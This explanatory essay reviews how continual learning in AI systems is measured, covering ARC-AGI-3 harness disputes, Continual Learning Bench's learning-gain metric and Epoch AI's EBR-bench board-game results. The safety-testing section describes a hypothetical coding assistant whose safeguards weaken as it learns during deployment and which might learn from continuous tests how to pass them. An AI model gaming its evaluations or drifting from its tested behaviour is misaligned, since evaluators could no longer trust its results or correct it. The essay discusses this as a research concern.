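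The harness also dropped the oldest material whenever the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds about 42 frames. People need about 50 actions for one level of vc33, a public game. The harness could therefore drop the start of a level before the model finished it, leaving only the model's notes on that part.

OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other uses compaction instead of deleting old material. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

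ARC Prize now reports results from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games with both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
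| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. For this model, remembering its earlier thinking mattered more than thinking harder about each move. Using the adapter was also cheaper, as the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the one that scored 62.7% cost $26,098.

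The 99.9% is the highest of six similar results, so 97% to 100% is a safer summary of Astra's scores with the adapter. In the Standard column, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

### Should carried reasoning count?

People remember why they made their last move, so it seems reasonable to let a model remember too. OpenAI adds that it trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available. A test that deletes this reasoning measures the model in a condition most of its users never encounter. Reasoning kept in context can also count as continual learning by Asawa's definition.

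The foundation originally objected to harnesses that people had designed around these games. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features, and the paper had predicted that companies would build the best harness ideas into their own services. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's records depend on "heavy prompt optimization", but that phrase doesn't describe either feature well.

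The objection to the adapter is that it makes models hard to compare. In July, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that it avoids settings specific to one provider so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapter, each model runs with different memory software, and ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's software carries forward. People outside OpenAI can check what Astra had learned at a given point only from its moves and visible notes.

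A common interface can also handicap some models more than others. The Decoder mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked some features.

Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that its coverage did this. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a difference of about 55 points. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 96.7% or more on the hidden ones. Since the hidden games are harder, Astra's advantage under those conditions is probably more than 55 points. Comparing scores from different harnesses therefore exaggerated the improvement, but it was very large with either one.

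ARC Prize now publishes both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The adapter result matters more for judging whether an AI could learn a job, because an employer would use those tools.

### Fewer actions than people on 96% of levels

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation's analysis confirms the figure, but only for one run, which used the Provider Adapter at maximum effort and scored 98.6%. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline. The analysis gives no such figure for the Standard harness.

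Astra is compared with the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize's summary uses the phrase "the median tested human", which is slightly misleading because it leaves out people who got stuck. Including them would make Astra look better, so the 96% doesn't depend on a weak human standard.

In the platform-game experiments of 2018, by contrast, the learning agent needed far more actions than people did. Astra's computation still cost about $315 per game in that run, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

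The count also leaves out whatever experience Astra had before the test. The foundation warns in its paper that a developer could train a model on thousands of artificial games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, and the model might then recognise a familiar kind of puzzle instead of learning a new one. Hidden games with different mechanics reduce this risk, but ARC Prize can't inspect the training data of commercial models. No published evidence shows that Astra's score came from such training.

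### Does Astra "saturate" the test?

OpenAI says Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning there is almost no room left for a higher score. This is true with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness Astra is 37 points short. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions.

The foundation nevertheless agrees that Astra has matched humans in action efficiency and calls the result a major milestone. It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, so they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. But Live Science quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people may look back and decide AGI was created at about this time, and that "it might be about this model."

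### Learning within a game and between games

Astra learns while it plays. In one game it tracked its plans in its own shorthand, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for changing the length of a coloured mechanism. ARC Prize also tested it with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In the game tu93, Astra first wrote a program to solve the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Its later work built on what it had learned earlier in the same game.

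A system doesn't need to retain any of this after the game ends. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that the Standard harness carries a model's notes "throughout the environment", meaning for one game, and the scoring gives no credit for remembering anything longer. The designers also tried to make the games different enough that memories of one wouldn't help much in another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate programs. A system that forgot everything after each game could therefore get the same score as one that remembered it all.

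The human testers, by contrast, typically tried about nine games in a session, so they could carry what they had learned about the format from one game to the next, though not the rules of a particular game.

The learning period is also much shorter than the data engineer's six months. People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes. Later levels build on earlier ones, so players have little need to unlearn anything, whereas she had to when the database changed. A model can therefore do very well on ARC-AGI-3 without showing that it could learn her job.

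Even within a game, the score doesn't measure how much a model gained from experience. Researchers could measure this with a stateless baseline, by starting a model on the fifth level with no memory of the first four and counting how many more actions it needs. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't include this test. The closest substitute is the gap between the two harnesses, which is 45 points at high effort. But the Standard harness still keeps notes from earlier levels, and the adapter also saves the model from working out the current level again after each move. The gap therefore combines the benefits of remembering earlier levels and remembering the previous turn.

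The software company Agno has tried carrying notes from one run to another. Its *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* claims that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 by itself and 96.42 with notes that GPT-5.6 had made while playing. Nobody independent has verified the result. If the notes came from the same 25 games, the smaller model may simply have followed instructions for winning them, much like the program that replays people's moves. A better test would be to give a model notes from 24 of the games and see whether they help it play the 25th more efficiently.

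## Continual Learning Bench: comparing a system with and without its past

In an ordinary benchmark, the model carries nothing over from one task to the next, and its score is an average over all the tasks. This tests what the model can already do, so it can't show improvement with experience. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) describes a similar weakness in research on improving agents. Researchers usually tune an agent once against a fixed benchmark, then report the improvement as if it were a stable property of their method.

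### Safety tests that expire

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, argues that continual learning also undermines safety testing. Developers and outside evaluators mostly test a model at release and assume that the results hold for every user afterwards. The paper describes a system after turn t of session s by its internal state z(s,t), which includes its context, notes and weights. A frozen system's state is always z(0,0), so one test can cover every copy. If the system learns, each copy's state depends on its experience, so two copies of the same release can diverge. The paper therefore calls for evaluators to study trajectories, the paths that a system's abilities and tendencies take as it learns.

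The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the danger with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then updates its weights based on users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them are security professionals with good reasons for asking. CodeBot learns that an objection usually means the request was legitimate, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less often. Its original test results no longer reflect how it behaves, even though nobody attacked it. If CodeBot were tested continuously, it might learn from the tests how to pass them.

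The article limits this concern to changes in weights, since a user can delete a harmful document from a system's memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include learning through context and notes, and they note that long conversations can already weaken a model's safeguards. Their definition is more useful for current systems, because most of them learn through context and notes.

They propose putting copies of a system through long sequences of controlled interactions, some with simulated hostile users. Evaluators would periodically pause the learning and test what the system can do and what it tends to do. The results could also be used to train monitors to predict how a deployed copy will change.

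This may not work if small differences in experience grow into large differences in behaviour, as small disturbances do in the weather. A system might also settle into a harmful pattern that none of the test sequences reached. Good trajectories therefore can't rule out a danger, however many there are, although a single bad one is enough to prove it exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues say we don't yet know how serious these obstacles are, and recommend finding out with today's systems.

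### Six domains with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench tracks how well a system does its work as it gains experience, which is one part of such a trajectory. Asawa and other researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Snorkel AI released it in June 2026. It has 301 problems in six domains. The problems in each domain share a hidden structure, which the system has to discover as it works through them in sequence.

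| Domain | Problems | What a system can discover | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied frequencies accurately |
| Software repair | 19 | How two open-source projects are organised | Fixing each bug in few steps |
| Disease studies | 20 | Which traits affect survival in a fictional disease | Predicting survival for 36 groups of patients |
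| Database questions | 40 | What the tables and columns mean | Answering correctly after few queries |
| Poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Winning chips |
| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates for different products and cities | Forecasting demand accurately |

Continual Learning Bench is meant to give even a very capable system that is new to the tasks plenty of room to improve, with early problems that reveal something useful for later ones. Its designers decided that stringing together tasks from existing benchmarks wouldn't work, because those tasks are deliberately varied and mostly reward what a model learned in training.

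Two of the researchers reviewed each domain first. Two or three specialists then judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early problems would help with later ones, and whether the improvement would be large enough to detect. Each round of review took a specialist about two hours on average.

### Forty questions about one database

The database domain uses Amazon product reviews for office products, electronics and musical instruments, spread over ten tables. The system doesn't get a description of the tables, and the researchers made them awkward in realistic ways. For example, the price column is called "prc" and holds cents for electronics but dollars for the other two categories. Another column contains an outdated rating for only 30% of office products.

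The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A correct answer after q queries earns

r = 1 − q/15

and a wrong answer earns nothing. On the first question, the system has to find out how everything is organised. If it takes ten queries, it earns 0.33.

Question 8 asks for the number of verified purchases in electronics. By then, a system that learns will have identified which table holds the electronics reviews and which column marks verified purchases, so it needs one query and earns 0.93. A system without that experience would need two or three queries and earn 0.80 to 0.87.

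After question 20, the researchers change the database. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so a query that uses it runs without an error but returns an outdated price. In musical instruments, the review dates move into separate columns for year and month, and 30% of the original timestamps disappear. The old table of product attributes loses some rows, and a new table replaces it.

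The best system in this domain, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.1 of a possible 40 points when it kept its history and 8.2 when it didn't.

### Reward and learning gain

A system can earn a high total without learning anything. In the interview *Benchtalks #3* (Snorkel AI, 2026), Asawa imagines a GPT-7 that is more capable than GPT-6 but no better at learning. GPT-7 would still earn a higher total because it would need fewer queries from the start.

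The researchers therefore run each system in two ways. In one, it keeps its history from earlier problems. In the other, the stateless baseline, they wipe its memory before every problem. (Epoch AI makes a similar comparison in EBR-bench.) The learning gain on problem t is

g(t) = r(t) with history − r(t) without history

A difficult question is difficult both times, so its difficulty mostly cancels out.

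The domains use different scales, so the researchers divide the average gain by the room the system had to improve:

normalised gain = (average with history − average without history) / (maximum − average without history)

For Claude Code in the database domain, using totals instead of averages, this is (22.1 − 8.2) / (40 − 8.2), or 44%.

They also report a normalised reward, which compares every system with the same reference point, GPT-5.4 without any history:

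normalised reward = (average with history − reference) / (maximum − reference)

An invented example shows how reward and gain can disagree. Suppose the maximum score is 1.

| System | Without history | With history | Learning gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 20% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 43% |

System A has the higher score, but system B learned five times as much. An employer who needs the work done this week should choose A. If the job lasts for months, B may be the better choice, provided it keeps improving.

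The disease studies produced an extreme case of this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems tested but also the lowest score. Its predictions were much worse without its notes, but even with the notes they were worse than predicting the average survival rate for every group of patients.

### Did plain in-context learning win?

The researchers tested five models with several kinds of memory, none of which changes the model's weights. Plain in-context learning keeps the whole history in the context. With a notepad, the model writes and updates its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones, while ACE maintains a playbook. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that compact long histories.

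The table gives results from the paper and from Snorkel AI's leaderboard in late November 2026.

| System | Reward, paper (%) | Reward, leaderboard (%) | Gain, paper (%) | Gain, leaderboard (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 19.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 30 |
| Plain context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 39 |
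| Plain context, Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 50 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 18 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 32 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 14 |
| Plain context, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 8 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 63 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 27 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 13 |
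| Plain context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | −7.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 15 |

The researchers' main conclusion is that plain in-context learning beats systems designed for memory. The fairest check is to compare systems that use the same model, and GPT-5.4 is the only model they tested with every kind of memory except Claude Code. With GPT-5.4, plain in-context learning earned the highest reward, but Mem0 matched its gain in the paper and exceeded it on the leaderboard.

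Differences between the baselines account for part of Mem0's gain. In software repair, Mem0 gained 2.98 points and plain context gained 0.69, but more than half of that difference arose because Mem0 had a lower baseline. The two baselines should be similar, since both are GPT-5.4 with no history, but the researchers ran each baseline only once per domain. The paper's margins of error for gain in each domain are identical to those for reward, so they leave out the uncertainty in the baseline.

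Normalised reward avoids this problem by using one reference for every system. In the paper, plain context scores 20.1% (±9 points) on this measure and Mem0 scores 15.1% (±6 points), so the results don't establish that plain context is better than Mem0. They do show that plain context beat ACE, which cost over three times as much with the same model.

Snorkel AI exaggerates ACE's disadvantage in its summary of the interview, which describes a memory system with eight times the cost of in-context learning and a third of the gain. These figures appear to come from two different comparisons. With Gemini 3 Flash, ACE cost eight times as much as in-context learning and produced about half the gain. With Sonnet 4.6, it cost twice as much and produced a third of the gain.

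Sonnet 4.6 with plain context learned most clearly in furniture sales and radio monitoring, and gained little in software repair, disease studies and poker. Memory could also hurt performance. With a notepad, Sonnet won 115 big blinds (the larger of poker's two compulsory bets) over 120 hands, compared with 317 when it started every hand afresh.

### How systems failed to learn

The agent that kept changing its bed frame forecasts was overreacting to recent feedback. After each round, it received one score for its predictions across 75 combinations of product, city and year. After scoring 0.945, it predicted that one bed frame would sell about 228 units a year in New York, with almost no growth. When its score then slipped to 0.936, it raised its forecast for 2039 from 228 to 499, and predicted that sales would grow from 321 in 2036 to 580 in 2040.

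On the fifteenth problem, the agent that dismissed definitions in the disease studies failed to use older evidence. It had seen information about family history, education and a relevant protein in earlier studies, but it gave the same survival estimates for 28 of the 36 groups and scored almost nothing.

Asawa describes a third kind of failure in the database domain. Some models struggled to consider that their knowledge might be out of date, even when the researchers told them explicitly that the database had changed.

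Continual Learning Bench also divides each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when the system has only its earlier experience to use. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when it has some feedback about the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable overall. Plain context and Claude Code were better at adapting, and GPT-5.4 with plain context showed almost no stability. But the stability figures depend on very few problems. In poker, only five of the 120 hands begin a new stage, and the system has no earlier experience at the first of those.

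### The leaderboard and Claude Fable 5

The top three systems are in the same order in the paper and on the leaderboard, but some other results changed a lot. Opus 4.7's reward rose from 10.2% to 18.3%, and the gain of GPT-5.4 with a notepad doubled. The detailed radio results and the costs didn't change, so Snorkel AI probably changed how it combines results across domains rather than retesting the systems.

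In late November, the leaderboard still had the same 12 systems, none using a model newer than Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April. Snorkel AI's leaderboards for other benchmarks already included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The best gain, about 25%, therefore reflects models from the spring of 2026, and later ones may do much better.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Asawa said in the interview that Anthropic researchers had used Continual Learning Bench around the time of the release, and that a system using Fable did better than the same kind of system using Opus or Sonnet. He was referring to a blog post, probably Lance Martin's "Designing loops with Fable 5", which Design Hub summarises in *Why Prompting Isn't Enough*.

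Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes what seems to be the same experiment. An agent answered a series of questions in separate sessions and kept its notes from one session to the next. Sonnet 4.6 wrote down its failures and guesses but rarely looked at them again. Opus 4.7 checked between 7% and 33% of its answers. In its best runs, Fable checked 73%, turned what it learned into rules and used them on later questions.

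These percentages show how carefully each model worked, but they aren't learning gains. The account doesn't give each model's scores with and without memory, so we can't tell how much of Fable's advantage came from learning and how much from being more capable to begin with. Anthropic's launch announcement did compare the models with and without memory, but on a different test. According to monkfrom.earth's *Claude Fable 5*, the same memory helped Fable three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8.

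### Changing the tasks or the kind of memory

A stateless baseline can show that a system's history helped, but not which part of it did. The system might have reused an earlier solution, or it might only have learned how to format its answers.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the tasks. It uses sequences designed so that parts of earlier solutions, evidence or working methods are useful later, and compares them with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee anything reusable. An agent that improved equally on both would probably be learning something general, such as the format, rather than reusing its earlier work. The tests cover coding, online research and language reasoning. Different kinds of memory were hard to tell apart on the ordinary sequences, but the differences were clearer on the designed ones. A benchmark built from loosely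 related tasks could therefore fail to show that one memory system is better than another.

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the kind of memory instead. They arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and finance, from easy to hard. After each task, the agent sees how the evaluator judged its work and can then write or revise "skills", which are reusable instructions for later tasks. The researchers compared three conditions, using two models in three of the fields.

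| What the agent keeps | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| Earlier tasks and feedback | 0.585 |
| Earlier tasks, feedback and a library of skills | 0.582 |

Comparing only the first and last conditions would have made the skill library appear to add 0.113. In the middle condition, keeping earlier tasks and feedback was enough to produce the whole improvement. This agrees with Continual Learning Bench, where elaborate memory systems did not clearly outperform keeping everything.

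The averages don't show that skills usually helped on tasks with one exact answer, while plain context did better on open-ended work in five of six comparisons. Guan and colleagues suggest that written skills tie an agent too closely to its earlier solutions. GPT-4o, the weakest model they tested, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning which answers the evaluator would accept, which is useful but only a small part of learning a job. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exact-answer questions rose from 0.32 to 0.86 when it kept earlier tasks and feedback, and adding skills made no further difference. Guan and colleagues took their tasks from existing benchmarks, which can be hard partly because answers must be in a particular form.

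### What learning gain leaves out

Normalised gain can be large even when the improvement is small, if the score without history is already near the maximum. Suppose a third invented system scores 0.90 without its history and 0.95 with it. Its normalised gain is 50%, higher than system B's 43%, although its score rose by only 0.05.

The maximum score is also unreachable in some domains. To get full marks in the database domain, a system would have to answer all 40 questions without running a single exploratory query, including the first, when it knows nothing about the tables. In radio monitoring, the researchers score every report against all 13 channels, but eight of these are almost silent for the first 30 scans. Even a perfect learner would score below 100%, so a gain of 25% is more than a quarter of what is possible, though nobody has calculated how much more.

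Gain doesn't account for cost. Gemini 3 Flash with plain context had about two-thirds of Sonnet's gain at a quarter of the price, so an employer might prefer it. Keeping the full history in context also becomes more expensive as the history grows. The benchmark's longest sequence has 120 short poker hands, which may be too few to show the advantages a memory system would have in a long deployment.

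The order of tasks can also affect the result. Continual Learning Bench reduces this effect by shuffling problems within each stage where possible and averaging over five runs. Guan and colleagues gave every agent the same tasks in the same order, from easy to hard, so their results don't show how an agent would do in a real job, where tasks arrive in a less orderly sequence.

Learning gain also cannot distinguish a system that failed to learn from one that had little left to learn. The software problems come from two public projects, tablib and tenacity, which models may have seen in training. GPT-5.4 earned about half of the available points on these problems without any history, compared with 14% in the database domain. Some of that score reflects general programming ability, but if the model already knew the projects, the test would underestimate its ability to learn an unfamiliar one.

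The gain also doesn't reflect what a system loses elsewhere. If a system learned the database by changing its weights and became worse at mathematics, or less careful about harmful requests, its gain would be the same. Researchers could check for such losses by pausing at intervals to run other tests, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. These checks will matter more once someone runs the benchmark on systems that update their weights, as Asawa's team hopes.

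Continual Learning Bench also has no published human scores. The specialists judged that a person could learn the hidden structure of the disease studies, where the AI systems learned almost nothing, but we don't know how quickly. Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of the domains. Until it publishes them, we can't compare a gain of 25% with a new data engineer's gain over the same 40 questions.

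## EBR-bench: playing one board game again and again

EBR-bench does have human scores, and it gives models a longer period of practice. A model plays the opening of a board game ten or more times and keeps notes. Epoch AI built the test to detect learning from experience, and models showed almost none when it launched in July 2026. By October, leading models' average scores were above the human median. The researchers had by then changed the scoring, the harness and the contents of the game, so the higher scores don't all mean the same thing.

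### Why Earthborne Rangers?

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, gets past animals and obstacles, and pursues missions. The launch report, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), explains that the researchers wanted a game that models would play badly at first, with nothing obvious to stop them from improving. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and long, so it requires strategy as well as tactics. Almost everything in it happens through cards, so a model can play without interpreting images well. Poor perception, which may have held models back on ARC-AGI-3, is thus less likely to explain low scores.

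A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 in-game days. EBR-bench covers the first five, which take an experienced person two to four hours. A player can complete up to 21 objectives in those five days, including missions, rewards and notable events. Epoch AI gives the model the rules, a card database and a map, but no list of objectives, so the model has to discover what earns points. In the standard test, the model plays ten times and is told that only the last two playthroughs count, so it can use the first eight to experiment.

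Epoch AI considers this a reasonable proxy for learning a job, because both involve figuring something out from scratch. But the game is more forgiving than most jobs, because each playthrough restarts on the first day under the same rules. A model can retry a decision that went badly, and the rules it has learned never become outdated.

### Fatigue

Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. The cards are the player's resources, and the deck also tracks health and time. When an animal or obstacle causes fatigue, the player loses cards from the top of the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out.

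The published figures fit a simple formula. If a player draws one card per round and loses f more to fatigue, a day lasts about

24 / (1 + f) rounds

The table uses this to extend the launch figures to all five days.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 39 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 | 27 |

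The expert therefore had nearly twice as many rounds as the models to complete objectives. An expert deals with each threat using few resources before moving on, while the models often pressed on towards an objective and took the damage. Epoch AI thought this habit limited the models' scores more than anything else. Practice ought to help, because a player who ignores a threat soon sees the cards disappear.

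### Flat scores over 30 playthroughs

For the launch, the researchers had models play 10 or 30 times and scored the last fifth of the playthroughs. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat, far below the expert's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did modestly better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. Gemini's in-game fatigue dropped sharply in playthroughs 21 to 24, but only because the model was ending those games as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones.

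The models also experimented little with their decks, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. A player chooses one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which makes 32 basic types of deck. A run of 30 playthroughs includes 24 for practice, enough to try most types, but each model played a single type in 50% to 100% of its practice games. Newer models didn't experiment more, and GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. The models' tactics didn't improve either, though concentrating on tactics could have been a sensible reason to keep the same deck.

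To find out whether better notes would help, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. With the guide, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the ordinary ten-playthrough test. The researchers called this gain modest, since the guide was close to an answer key. They later wrote a more explicit guide, with a recommended deck and steps to follow, which helped more. The first result therefore probably underestimates how much models could gain from advice, although following explicit steps takes less understanding than applying general advice.

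The launch results came from only one to three runs per model, too few to rule out a small improvement. Code execution, Claude Code and Codex made no significant difference in a few extra experiments. Epoch AI took the flat scores as evidence that AI systems were still fairly limited by what they had trained on.

On 14 August, Epoch AI still reported little or no learning from repeated play. It said EBR-bench would help it recognise a continual learning capability "should one emerge". Like Pacchiardi and colleagues, it warned that learning after release undermines safety testing.

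### The human players

The expert score at launch came from one experienced player, who had recently completed 20 of the 21 objectives. The researchers guessed that beginners would complete between 0 and 8 on their first playthrough, mostly towards the lower end. They had no measurements of how quickly people reach the expert's level.

Epoch AI began a larger, month-long study on 15 July. It recruited 15 people through the researchers' personal and professional networks, and their experience of this game and of games in general varied. Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. They played through a text interface and had almost the same information as the models. Epoch AI paid a 25% bonus for completing at least 10 objectives, which it labelled "better than AI", and a 50% bonus for at least 15. The best score by any person so far is 21.

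Two people dropped out, and the researchers excluded them from the results, which raised the average if those two were struggling. Thirteen people is a small group, and people who know the designers of a board game benchmark may well be better at board games than most. Participants could also stop early by naming their next two games as the ones to score, which models couldn't do.

The researchers measured each person's learning by subtracting the best of the first two scores from the best of the final two. People knew that their early games didn't count, so they may have played them less seriously, which would exaggerate their learning. But Epoch AI reviewed the records and found that participants made an earnest effort from the start. The benchmark's page now shows only the average and top human scores, so readers can't see how fast people improved.

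### The ablated learning score

On 27 July, Epoch AI changed the main result, which it calls the topline score, from the average of the last fifth of playthroughs to the better of the last two. It also started testing models in a second way. In an "ablated" run, a model gets only two playthroughs and an instruction to score as high as possible immediately. The ablated learning score is

topline score in a ten-playthrough run − topline score in a two-playthrough run

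This is a form of learning gain, but it may slightly understate learning because the shorter run isn't a fully stateless baseline. The model can still carry notes from its first game to its second.

Taking the better of two games raises a score even if the standard of play stays the same. A player who is equally likely to complete 4 or 8 objectives averages 6. The better of two games averages 7, because both go badly only a quarter of the time:

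(3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 4) = 7

Subtracting one topline score from another largely removes this advantage, since both use the better of two games. But scores from before the change aren't comparable with scores from after it.

An invented example shows why the topline score can't show learning by itself.

| Model | Topline, two playthroughs | Topline, ten playthroughs | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
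| Older model | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Newer model | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Slow starter | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The newer model's topline score is 57% of the objectives, about twice the older model's 29%. But it played just as well without the eight practice games, perhaps because it understood the rulebook better and chose a stronger deck. The slow starter learned the most from practice but still ranks below the newer model. Since September, Epoch AI has published charts of topline scores but analysed learning scores internally, so the public leaderboard doesn't show how much each model learned from practice.

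The first learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. A negative score means a model did worse after practice, which Epoch AI blames on poor notes. Poor notes also hurt the shopping agent in Zhang and colleagues' study.

### Astra and one powerful card

Scores jumped suddenly with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a 7 October update summarised on Epoch AI's staff page for Benjamin Ou, who co-wrote the launch report. Stewart (2026) describes this as "a creative way to break" the benchmark in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

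The card lets a player bypass much of what the researchers wanted to test, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The top human participant had also used it this way. Earlier models had played the card without making full use of it.

On 22 September, Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from all the reference materials. It accepts that Astra's approach was legitimate, but says it wants to measure learning more broadly than by whether a model can find "one weird trick". A ban also makes practical sense because a model that can complete all 21 objectives in its first two playthroughs has no room to improve, so its learning score can't rise above zero.

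But a good player might well learn that one card makes most of the game's difficulties irrelevant, just as an employee who finds a legitimate way to skip most of a tedious process has learned something valuable about the job. Whether Astra's discovery counts as learning from experience depends on how it happened. Astra might have recognised the card's potential from the database before its first game, which would show skill at reading and planning, or it might have tried the card, seen what it did and written that down for later. A two-playthrough run with the card allowed would help to tell these apart, because a high score would mean that Astra needed little practice.

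Epoch AI replaced the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results from the new version, with the ban in place, and published Astra's score from that version too. Other models kept their old scores. The ban didn't significantly change the topline score in experiments with several models at or near the frontier, so the researchers expect the old and new results to remain comparable.

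The comparison with people is less reliable because the human participants played before the card was banned, and the top participant relied on it. The models' current scores come from a harder version of the game than the top human score does.

The researchers also added an alternative harness because models kept repeating the same strategies. In this harness, a head agent can have up to four subagents playing separate games at once, and it can't start the scored games until all the practice games have finished. New models now play in this harness with the card banned, alone with the card banned, and alone with the card allowed. The leaderboard uses only the results from playing alone with the card banned.

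### Learning scores after the summer

In its October reply to an outside audit, Epoch AI reported that in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other frontier models had learning scores between 2 and 3. The researchers describe this as a modest improvement over time in learning through notes.

These scores are better evidence of learning than Astra's perfect games, because they compare each model with itself. The figure for Opus 5.5 still needs some caution, because the reply doesn't identify the setting it came from. The highest result from several settings is likely to include some luck. If the setting allowed the card, finding that one trick might account for much of the gain.

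The number of runs also matters. The researchers reduced the sample for their larger experiments from ten runs to five. Suppose a model's score typically varies by 3 objectives from one run to the next (this figure is invented). The difference between two averages of five runs would then have a standard error of

√(3²/5 + 3²/5) ≈ 1.9 objectives

A learning score of 2 or 3 would be hard to distinguish from luck, while a score of 5 would probably be real.

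Memory settings can affect scores about as much as practice does. GPT-5.5's topline score was 13.3 percentage points (2.8 objectives) higher with context compaction at 250,000 tokens than with compaction near the context limit. Claude Fable 5's score was 11.9 points (2.5 objectives) lower with the earlier compaction.

More practice didn't seem to help. Epoch AI also ran models for 18 playthroughs, but stopped in September because the runs were expensive and consistently showed no improvement. The researchers decided this before they reported Opus 5.5's gain, so longer runs may be worth trying again with models that do learn from their first ten playthroughs. People may need dozens to master the game.

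### What the auditors criticised

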